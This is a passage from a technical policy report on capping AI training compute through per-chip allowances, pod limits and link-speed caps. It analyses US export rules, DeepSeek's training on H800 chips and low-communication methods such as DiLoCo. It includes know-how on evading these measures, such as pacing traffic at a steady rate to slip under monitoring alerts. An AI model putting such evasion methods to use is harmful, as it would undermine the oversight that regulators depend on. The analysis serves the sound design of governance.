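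With an allowance of 10^21 operations a month each, 16 chips can perform 4.8 × 10^22 in three months. That is about what 16 H100s achieve at 40% utilisation, so the cap would barely affect an ordinary training run. It is useful because it guarantees a limit that a developer could not raise by writing better software or, provided the chip counts every operation equally, by switching to 8-bit numbers. A faster chip would use up its allowance sooner. One of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, at 4 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, would do so in about a week.

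A monthly allowance still accumulates over a long run. A lifetime allowance avoids this, but it would have to be large enough for years of useful work. An H100 running at 40% for five years performs about 6 × 10^22 operations, so a pod of 16 H100s with that lifetime allowance could still put 10^24 operations into one model if its owner used the whole allowance on it over several years. Neither type of allowance limits the number of pods.

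The cap restricts both training and inference because a chip can't tell them apart. To keep one GB200 rack below 10^22 operations over 90 days, the proposed treaty's monitoring threshold, a regulator would have to limit each chip to 4.6 × 10^19 operations a month. That is about 14 hours of work at training speed, and the limit would be the same for a company using the rack to answer customers' questions.

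A regulator can't assume that a chip with a high compute count has been used for training, because serving a popular model also takes a lot of compute. Rahman cites an estimate that a model's lifetime inference compute is usually within a factor of ten of its training compute.

The rate of operations distinguishes training from inference slightly better, but still not well enough. When a model generates text, memory speed usually limits the chip, so the chip performs fewer operations per second than in training. Lucid Computing estimates that a GB200 rack serving a very large model could generate about 100,000 tokens per second, at 8 × 10^11 operations per token. That is 22% of the rack's peak in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, compared with about 40% for training. A cap just high enough to allow this text generation would cut training speed by less than half. It would also restrict inference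 on long documents, because reading a prompt depends on arithmetic speed and can keep the chip as busy as training.

A regulator would also have to keep adjusting the allowance, because the service a given number of operations provides is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Faster chips and larger racks

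*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that performance per chip in leading systems grew 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a limit on the number of chips in a pod would allow about ten times as much computation after five years, unless each chip's performance were also capped.

The change can be more abrupt in the formats that developers use. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, now in full production, has 72 chips, as the GB200 rack does. Without sparsity, it is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 rack in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit, at 1,260 PFLOP/s. If a developer could train in 8-bit throughout at 40% utilisation, one rack would reach 10^24 operations in 23 days and 10^25 in about seven and a half months. Seven and a half months is shorter than the longest run that Epoch AI considers sensible, so a single rack could produce a model above the EU's threshold without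 exchanging any data with another pod, if officials counted each 8-bit operation as one.

Racks are also getting larger. The trade publication Hashrate Index reports that Nvidia plans a 144-chip rack for the second half of 2027 that would run at 15,000 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with the 3,600 PFLOP/s Nvidia lists for its Vera Rubin rack. Moving to the new rack would let a pod limited to "one rack" run about four times as fast, and a pod limited to 72 chips about twice as fast.

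Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting their limit in H100-equivalents, so that a pod of faster chips must contain fewer of them. They also limit each pod to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. But their draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, which give the same result for the H100 and different results for newer chips. The first is a speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes a Rubin chip equal to slightly more than four H100s. The second multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, which makes a Rubin chip equal to almost nine H100s at its 8-bit speed. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore allow three Rubin chips in a pod under the first definition and one under the second. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so an owner would have to divide each rack into at least 24 pods.

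## How slow must links between groups be to hold back ordinary training?

Pods that train one model together in the ordinary way must exchange data at every step. If a link limit makes each exchange slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting and the slowdown factor rises. Inference needs far less traffic, so the same limit might hold back training while still letting a pod serve users.

Rates below are in gigabytes, megabytes or kilobytes per second (GB/s, MB/s and kB/s), with eight bits to a byte.

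### What has to cross a pod's edge

Besides data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, developers use expert parallelism to divide the work of training mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many alternative blocks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer chips must send each token's data to those holding its experts and then collect the results.

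Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that developers can divide training among chips in only four ways. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A developer can split each multiplication by data or by layer width, or assign whole multiplications to different chips by layer or by expert. A link limit that holds back all four methods therefore holds back ordinary training however the developer arranges it.

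Expert parallelism works as poorly over slow links as tensor parallelism does. Most of the traffic in ordinary training already stays on fast links. In *Rail-only*, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated that training a trillion-parameter model on eight-chip servers sends about 300 gigabytes between chips in the same server but only about 6 gigabytes between chips in different servers. The traffic that normally leaves a pod consists of gradients and activations, the intermediate results of pipeline parallelism.

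With data parallelism, each pod sends its own gradient and needs the average of everyone's. If a central server does the averaging, the traffic in each direction equals the size of one gradient. Without a server the pods have to pass partial sums among themselves. Adding up one number held by each of N pods takes at least N − 1 messages before any pod can know the total, and another N − 1 to inform the rest. The minimum per pod is therefore

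2(N − 1)/N

messages for each number in the gradient, which is close to two when there are many pods. A central server halves the load on each pod's link, and a developer could put that server somewhere the link limit doesn't apply.

Pipeline traffic depends on the number of tokens instead. A pod that holds some of the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have to send 16,384 numbers per token, or 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and receive about as much in return.

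Inference traffic is much lighter. Requests enter the pod and answers leave it as lists of tokens. Each token is a position in the model's vocabulary, and 17 bits (about two bytes) are enough for a vocabulary of 128,000. One pod's answers don't depend on another's, so each pod can run inference on its own.

### A model with 671 billion parameters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare the two kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per number, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes, which each pod has to send and receive at every step. A step plausibly takes on the order of 10 seconds, so training needs about 134 GB/s in each direction, or roughly 10^11 bytes per second.

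The inference estimate starts from measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put this model's throughput at around 10,000 tokens per second per chip or lower. At two bytes per token, a 72-chip pod needs up to 1.4 MB/s of traffic, or roughly 10^6 bytes per second. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

Measurements on older chips give a similar inference figure. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s. For 72 chips, that scales to 0.94 MB/s in and 0.4 MB/s out.

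If the chips wait while the pods exchange gradients, the slowdown factor is

slowdown factor ≈ 1 + G ÷ (r × T)

where G is the size of the gradient, r is the link limit and T is the time the chips spend computing in each step. The table applies this to the 671-billion-parameter model with 10 seconds of computing per step. It assumes that the limit covers the whole pod and that a central server does the averaging. Without the server, the exchanges would take up to twice as long.

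| Link limit for the whole pod | Time for one exchange | Slowdown factor | Steps in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (72 ports at 50 GB/s each) | 0.4 seconds | 1.04 | 750,000 |
| 25 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 44 | 18,000 |
| 1 GB/s | 22 minutes | 135 | 5,800 |
| 125 MB/s (a one-gigabit card) | 3 hours | about 1,100 | 720 |
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | about 134,000 | 5 |
| 125 kB/s | 124 days | about 1.1 million | 0 |

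A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 200 GB200 racks. If communication between racks were limited to 1 GB/s per rack, all 200 together would do the work of one and a half racks. At 125 MB/s, they would do less than a single rack.

Scher and colleagues use the 25-gigabit figure in their definition of a cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later conceded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that this definition leaves a loophole for training spread over several sites.

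Developers could reduce the waiting by having each pod process more text between exchanges. To stay busy during a three-hour exchange, a pod would have to process about 1,000 times as much text per step as usual. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text in a step improves the gradient less and less. The operations would still count toward a legal threshold, but the model would learn little from most of them. Low-communication training avoids this problem because each pod updates its own copy of the model many times between exchanges.

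The link limit also has to match the size of the model, because a smaller model has a smaller gradient. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations suits a model of about 910 billion parameters, and one of 10^24 suits a model of about 91 billion. To slow training by a factor of 100 with 10-second steps, the limit would have to be about 1.8 GB/s for the first model and 180 MB/s for the second. So lowering the compute threshold by a factor of 100 requires a link limit 10 times lower. A developer can also train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, which shrinks the gradient further.

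Google DeepMind has measured ordinary training over slow links between real data centres. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the Midwest, the South, the Great Plains and the West of the United States. Each step of ordinary data-parallel training took more than 10 to 20 times as long as a step of their low-communication method in a single data centre. They call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they had not reserved extra bandwidth between the sites, as a serious project would have done, but a link limit would prevent a developer from doing so.

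### Why the limit has to be on data rate

Moving data slows very large training runs even without any rule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the most efficient way to divide a training run among chips. In their simulations of three-month runs on H100s, utilisation starts to fall at around 10^28 operations, and runs above about 10^31 are impossible.

The lower bound comes mainly from bandwidth. As developers add chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication and spends more of its time moving data. Developers can keep adding chips if they accept the waste.

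The upper bound comes from latency, the minimum delay before a message arrives, and extra chips do not help with that. Epoch AI gives a simplified version of the argument. A larger model needs more text and therefore more steps, so each step has to be shorter if the run is to finish on time. With tensor parallelism, chips exchange results about four times per layer in each step, and every exchange takes at least the latency. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, the largest possible model has

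N ≤ t × B ÷ (80 × L × ℓ)

parameters, where t is the length of the run, B is the number of tokens per step, L is the number of layers and ℓ is the latency. For three months, 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion. Training such a model would take about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Both bounds are far above existing thresholds. Utilisation starts to fall at 100 times California's threshold and 1,000 times the EU's. That point could be higher, because it depends on how quickly the critical batch size grows with the model, and Epoch AI found little published research on that. Using a faster growth rate reported by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, Epoch AI calculates that utilisation would not start to fall until about 3 × 10^30 operations.

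A regulator could try to recreate the latency bound at a lower level by delaying every message between pods, but developers would then use data parallelism, which the delay would barely slow. Tensor parallelism across pods would need about 480 exchanges per step for a 120-layer model, so a 10-millisecond delay would add almost five seconds. Data parallelism needs only about two exchanges, one to send the gradient and one to receive the average, so the same delay would add only 0.2% to a 10-second step. A cap on the data rate restricts both methods.

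### Choosing a limit between inference and training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out an example limit for pods of 128 H100s, based on Llama 3.1 405B. For most of pretraining, Meta held each copy of the model on a group of this size. The gradient is 810 gigabytes and a step took 6.2 seconds, so ordinary training needs 131 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction.

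For inference, they used Meta's figure of about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kB/s. Generating text is slower and would need about 17 kB/s. As a check, they also calculated that the same pod reads 45 kB/s of text during training. Gradient traffic was about 1.5 million times the highest of these rates, 85 kB/s.

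That leaves a wide range of possible limits, but Scher and Thiergart chose one near the bottom because they expected people to evade it. They assumed that a developer could use low-communication training to exchange data 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, reducing traffic to about 13 MB/s. To slow even such a run 100-fold, they suggested a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kB/s) in each direction. They present the figure as an illustration and call the adjustment for low-communication training a large source of error.

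The suggested limit is only 1.5 times the inference traffic that Scher and Thiergart estimated, and inference has since become much faster. At the rate LMSYS measured for DeepSeek, 128 H100s would process about 840,000 input tokens per second. Sending those at 17 bits each takes 1.8 MB/s, 14 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart expected that operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would cut the traffic to about 0.1 MB/s, just inside the limit. So the limit might still work, but only if every operator compressed its text very well.

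Pipeline parallelism is harder to hold back than data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods of 128 chips, with each pod holding some of one model's layers. They assume that the developer has designed the model to send only 5,000 numbers per token between layers. A link of 125 kB/s would then carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer could compress the data 100-fold. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens per second on about as many chips, so they conclude that the pipeline would be about 2,000 times slower even with that compression.

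That comparison holds for a model of Llama's size, but their own example is a model 128 times deeper, which takes about 128 times as much computation per token. Even with unlimited links, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens of that model per second, so with compression the link limit would slow training by a factor of about 16. Such a model would be far larger than any that developers train today, but the example shows that a link limit slows a pipeline less when each pod holds a deeper section of the model.

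Pipelines also weaken the case for looser limits. At 1 GB/s, the link could carry 100,000 tokens per second for the narrow model without compression, 1/26 of the rate in Llama's training. With 100-fold compression, it could carry 10 million, and the limit would no longer slow the training of a model of Llama's size. Nobody has shown that developers can compress activations that much without damaging the model.

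To enforce their limit, Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between a slow setting, such as 1 megabit per second, and a fast one, such as 400 gigabits per second, for occasional jobs like loading a model. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position. The slow setting is so low that an ordinary wireless link could get around it by carrying data faster. Scher and Thiergart compare 500 megabits per second, which is enough for some distributed training, to the speed of a 5G phone. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

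### An experiment on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used their two servers to measure how much traffic different workloads send. The two chips in each server communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s) connected the servers. They averaged the readings over five minutes.

| Workload | What they ran | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B over both servers for 400 steps | 2–3 GB/s |
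| Ordinary training, mixture of experts | Fine-tuning of a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B on one server, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL, 1024 × 1024 pixels | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2, clips of about five seconds | short, widely spaced bursts below 1 MB/s |
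| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B, with the servers exchanging updates every 500 steps | almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

Both ordinary training runs sent at least 200,000 times as much data per second as text inference. Their traffic came in short bursts close to the full speed of the link, and it looked steady on the charts only because of the averaging.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether images and video, which are much larger than text, would break the limit. Text, image and video inference all stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded. But the image test ran at only half a request per second, and its peak rate implies about 1.4 MB per image. A pod producing 10 images per second would need about 14 MB/s, so operators serving images at scale would need a looser limit than text services.

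Even for text, a limit of 1 MB/s may be too low for a large pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for 72 busy chips running DeepSeek-R1, so the operator would have to compress the tokens. They describe their thresholds as specific to their models and cluster, and would let operators who show they need a higher one negotiate it. A limit of 10 MB/s would leave room for uncompressed text, and one exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradient would still take a day and a half.

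The low-communication run was a test of whether a developer could hide training from the monitoring software. It cut the total data sent between the servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The software still raised an alert, because the spikes in traffic were far above its threshold of 1 MB/s. A second alert would go off if the servers exchanged more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

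This result shows that the software can detect a developer who makes little effort to hide the traffic. An owner could send each exchange at a steady 0.5 MB/s, which adds up to 1.8 gigabytes an hour and triggers neither alert. Sending the 100 gigabytes would then take about 56 hours. An alert also requires someone outside the pod to receive and act on it, so it cannot serve as a local rule.

A hard limit slows the traffic without anyone having to respond. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep prohibited training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but the runs they measured had no such limit. At a rough estimate from their figures, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes, which took about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s, would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. The low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The hard limit would therefore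 make ordinary training impractical on these servers, but it would slow the low-communication run only by a factor of about 20.

The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out. They used four chips, whereas production systems often use dozens for a single copy of a model. Their models fitted on one or two chips, so the tests covered few of the ways developers combine different kinds of parallelism. They did not test the experimental runs that take up much of AI companies' computing time, or scientific work such as weather simulation. The monitoring software covered only the main network card and the PCIe links, and the chips' owner could have falsified its readings.

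The text inference test ran each copy of Llama 2 70B on a single server, so only requests and answers had to cross the network. Large services would have to send more data between servers. LMSYS, for example, spread DeepSeek's experts across 12 servers, which had to exchange data for every layer. A 1 MB/s limit around each server would have slowed that system severely. The limit would have to surround all 96 chips instead, and a developer could then use those chips at full speed to train a model.

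## What happened when export rules capped each chip's link speed?

A government has tried capping chips' link speed once, to control exports rather than to enforce a compute threshold. For about a year from October 2022, US rules let companies sell powerful AI chips to China without a licence if the chips exchanged data slowly enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained a leading model on chips that Nvidia had designed to fit those rules.

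### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The test came from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. A chip that met two conditions needed a licence for export to China, which the bureau would normally refuse.

The first condition was a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s between the chip and other chips, counting both directions and all of the chip's connections except those to memory. The second was a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion and scores 4,992. The H100 scores about 15,800.

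The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the links and leaving the arithmetic speed unchanged. By November 2022 it was selling the A800, which differs from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which is 400 GB/s instead of 600, according to Lenovo Press. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it.

Nvidia did not disclose exactly how the H800 differed from the H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* repeats an early Reuters figure of about 300 GB/s. DeepSeek, which ran thousands of the chips, reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the speed fell from 900 GB/s to 400, or from 450 to 200 in each direction. The 400 GB/s figure fits the rule better, because PCIe counted toward the total and can carry up to 128 GB/s on an H100, which brings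 the H800 to about 530 GB/s.

The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, so a software setting would not have been enough to comply. Nvidia told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The cap was therefore strictly a local rule, because the manufacturer built it in before sale and nobody had to monitor the chip afterwards.

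The cap did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect. H800 servers used the same 50 GB/s network port per chip as H100 servers, and a buyer could link thousands of them. The cap only reduced the speed of the links inside a server from nine times the network's speed to four times. A separate part of the rule covered items destined for supercomputers in China, but it depended on what exporters knew about their customers' plans.

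### The 2023 rewrite

A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau said it had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It replaced the test with one based on two measures of arithmetic:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

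performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Total processing performance is essentially the 2022 score with a clearer definition. Density is that performance divided by the chip's area, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the density was at least 5.92. For a band of weaker chips, exporters could notify the government in advance instead of applying for a licence.

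The bureau added the density measure because buyers might combine many small chips to match a large one. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called this concern "chiplet workarounds". Any per-chip cap faces this problem. The bureau responded by restricting more kinds of chip, but it still did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect.

The rule removed the transfer-rate test from entry 3A090, though one passage has caused confusion about this. When a commenter asked how to calculate the rate, the bureau replied, under Topic 21, that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. But the revised entry contains no transfer rate, and according to section C.1, its new paragraphs replace the old ones entirely. The entry is the binding text, and the reply may be left over from an earlier draft. A transfer-rate test of 150 GB/s remains only in a lower-level entry, 3A991, which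 mainly restricts exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

| Chip | Performance score | NVLink speed, both directions | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
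| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept the H100's full link speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

Total processing performance and performance density still determine whether a chip needs a licence, but needing one no longer rules out a sale to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that the US would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 (Reuters, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its total processing performance is more than three times the limit. A revision in January 2026 introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth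 below 6,500 GB/s, neither of which measures the speed of the links between chips.

### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

DeepSeek described its training run in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 is the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, and has the same 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training compute was about

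6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and more than three times the level at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek estimates that the whole run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

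DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink connections. Instead, they divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens' data had to cross the network between servers in layer after layer. Communication took about as long as computation, so a chip that did them one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting.

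To avoid this, DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which sends batches of text through the pipeline from both ends at once. Each chip works on two batches, calculating for one while it moves data for the other. Communication then adds almost no time, as long as it takes no longer than computation.

The engineers also reduced the traffic. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers and sent its data over the network once for each of those servers. NVLink then passed the data to the chips that held the chosen experts. DeepSeek gives NVLink's speed as 160 GB/s, which is below the nominal 200 GB/s and 3.2 times the network's speed. Sending the data as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halved its size. In trial runs on smaller models, 8-bit training changed the error by less than 0.25%.

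Working around the slower links took some computing power as well as engineering effort. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for communication. Dividing the 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the chip-hours of pretraining gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 17% of its peak in 8-bit, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. Meta reached about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3.

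It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the slower links, because nobody has published a matching run on H100s and mixture-of-experts models are difficult to run at high utilisation on any chip. Most of DeepSeek's methods also dealt with traffic between servers, which H800s carry as fast as H100s. DeepSeek says it fitted each server with eight 400-gigabit network cards to compensate for the slower NVLink, but a typical H100 server has the same number. The clearest effect of the cap was that DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism.

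### What follows for pod limits

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a cap on each chip's link speed does little to limit training compute when a developer can connect as many chips as it likes. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, about 37,000 H800s would have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The H800's links were less than half as fast as the H100's, but still far faster than any link limit proposed for pods.

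Chipmakers can also design around a published limit quickly. Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia was selling a compliant chip that reduced only link speed, the quantity the rule capped. A pod limit would give chipmakers a similar incentive to increase whatever it left out, such as the speed of each chip in the pod.

DeepSeek never faced a pod limit, so its training run doesn't show that one would fail. The training depended on network traffic that a pod limit would block. Each server could send 400 GB/s over its network cards. If each server had been a pod with a link limit of 1 GB/s, the exchanges between experts would have taken about 400 times as long, and DualPipe could not have hidden the delay. Buying more H800s would not have helped, since every added server would have had the same slow link.

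The case also does not show that a pod limit would work. DeepSeek adapted its model and software to the chips it could get, and developers would adapt theirs to a pod limit.

### The government's request for a pod limit

In section D.2 of the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of exported chips to train powerful models. Such a mechanism would be much closer to a pod limit. The bureau proposed to exempt products that had one from the export restrictions, so a chipmaker would gain a market by building it.

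The bureau's example was a product containing a set of accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards. Up to, say, 256 accelerators could exchange data at high speed, but the set could communicate with anything outside it at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The devices would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, as in RAND's Fixed Set proposal, which appeared three months later.

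Limiting data in only one direction would make the product easier to use. If only outgoing data were limited, an operator could load a large model quickly, but gradients would leave slowly, which would still hold back ordinary data parallelism.

The 1 GB/s limit applies to the whole set, so each of 256 accelerators gets about 4 MB/s, or 1/12,800 of the speed of an H800's network port. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have formed eight such sets. Ordinary training slows by a factor of about 135 at this limit, so the eight sets together would have done much less work than one set alone.

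A single set could still have trained DeepSeek-V3. It has enough memory, and at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, pretraining would have taken about 14 months. A set of 256 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 operations in under four months and 10^25 in about three years. The example would therefore suit a threshold at the EU's level or higher, but it is far too loose for the proposed treaty. The bureau said it aimed to allow AI training at a small or medium scale.

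The bureau asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, along with estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, provided none of these. It devoted one paragraph of a 21-page submission to the question and objected to on-chip governance altogether. It mainly argued that foreign customers would avoid American chips with such features for fear of privacy violations and US government surveillance. It also doubted that the mechanisms could be used to track semiconductors, since companies ship more than a trillion of them each year.

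The tracking objection does not apply to the bureau's example, because the devices check one another and report to nobody. The trillion figure also includes every kind of chip, and frontier AI chips are a tiny fraction of that total.

The argument about customers is stronger, because a buyer may distrust a locked component whatever its stated purpose. The association says foreign companies, including some that the rules don't directly affect, already choose non-American parts to avoid export rules they can't fully understand. Overseas buyers account for more than 80% of American chip sales. But under the bureau's plan, makers would add the mechanism to chips they otherwise could not sell to China without a licence. For a Chinese customer in 2024, the legal alternative to a restricted American chip was often a weaker American chip or a Chinese one, so demand for restricted chips would have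 depended on how good those alternatives were. The association did not estimate that demand.

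## How far do low-communication training methods weaken the limits?

A link limit slows ordinary training because pods exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication training avoids most of that traffic by having each pod train its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices.

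### How DiLoCo works

Every pod starts a round with an identical copy of the model, whose parameters are θ. Each pod then trains on its own share of the text for H steps, as if it were training alone. Its chips exchange gradients over the fast links inside the pod, and nothing crosses the slow links. Because the pods read different text, their copies drift apart. After H steps, pod m has parameters θₘ, and it works out how far its copy has moved:

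Δₘ = θ − θₘ

This list contains one number per parameter, like a gradient, and the pods use it as one. They average their lists and use the result to update the shared starting copy θ. If they subtracted the average from θ, the new model would be the average of all the pods' copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Every pod then replaces its copy with the updated model and begins the next round.

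Each pod therefore sends one list per round instead of one gradient per step. The list is as long as a gradient, so the average traffic falls by a factor of H:

average data rate = G ÷ (H × T)

G is the size of the gradient and T is the computing time per step, as before. Ordinary training of the 671-billion-parameter model needs 134 GB/s in each direction. The average falls to 1.34 GB/s with 100 steps per round and to 0.27 GB/s with 500.

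The copies drift further apart in a longer round, so their average is a poorer guide to improving the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a trade-off for less communication. The loss was small in the original tests. For a model with 150 million parameters, going from 50 to 1,000 steps per round cut traffic 20-fold and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%.

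### Reducing the traffic further

In the original method, pods stop training while they exchange their lists, and the traffic comes in large bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes. Pods send the model's layers a few at a time, at different training steps, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while the data is in transit, so they lose little time unless an exchange takes longer than the time allowed for it. They also round each number they send to 4 bits.

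Douillard and colleagues tested this version by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two copies of the model. The method reached the same error as ordinary training while exchanging 400 times less data. They calculated that ordinary training would take 6.75 hours over an unlimited link and 1,097 hours over a one-gigabit link, which is 163 times as long. Their method would take 8.75 hours over the one-gigabit link, or 1.3 times as long as ordinary training over the unlimited link.

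Pods can also leave out most of the update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. Each number also needed 12 bits to record its position, so the update took about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times fewer than with 32-bit numbers. Participants recorded what they left out and added most of it to the next update.

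The next table applies the settings of two real training runs to the 671-billion-parameter model. The middle column uses 8-bit numbers and 100 steps per round, as in INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run. The last column uses Covenant-72B's compression and its 30 steps per round.

| Link limit for the whole pod | Slowdown, ordinary training | Slowdown, INTELLECT-1 settings | Slowdown, Covenant-72B settings |
|---|---|---|---|
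| 25 gigabits per second | 44 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 1 GB/s | 135 | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 125 MB/s (a one-gigabit card) | about 1,100 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 MB/s | about 134,000 | about 670 | about 60 |
| 125 kB/s | about 1.1 million | about 5,400 | about 490 |

These figures assume that pods wait during each exchange, and that a central server returns an average as compact as the update each pod sent. Covenant-72B had no such server, and its participants downloaded one another's updates, so each download grew with the number of participants. With 20 pods, this method would raise the last column's figure at 125 MB/s from 1.5 to about 10. The table also leaves out any loss of quality.

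A limit of 1 GB/s for the whole pod, which the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023, would do almost nothing against these methods. A limit of 1 MB/s would still slow training severely, but it may be too tight for inference, which needs up to 1.4 MB/s on a 72-chip pod. Training with Covenant-72B's settings averages 61 MB/s, only about 44 times that maximum, compared with 100,000 times for ordinary training. A regulator can still set a limit between what inference and training need, but with far less room for error.

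Scher and Thiergart already allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic when they set their example limit of 125 kB/s. Covenant-72B's settings reduce traffic about 2,200-fold compared with 16-bit gradients, which is within a factor of five of that allowance.

### What the training loses

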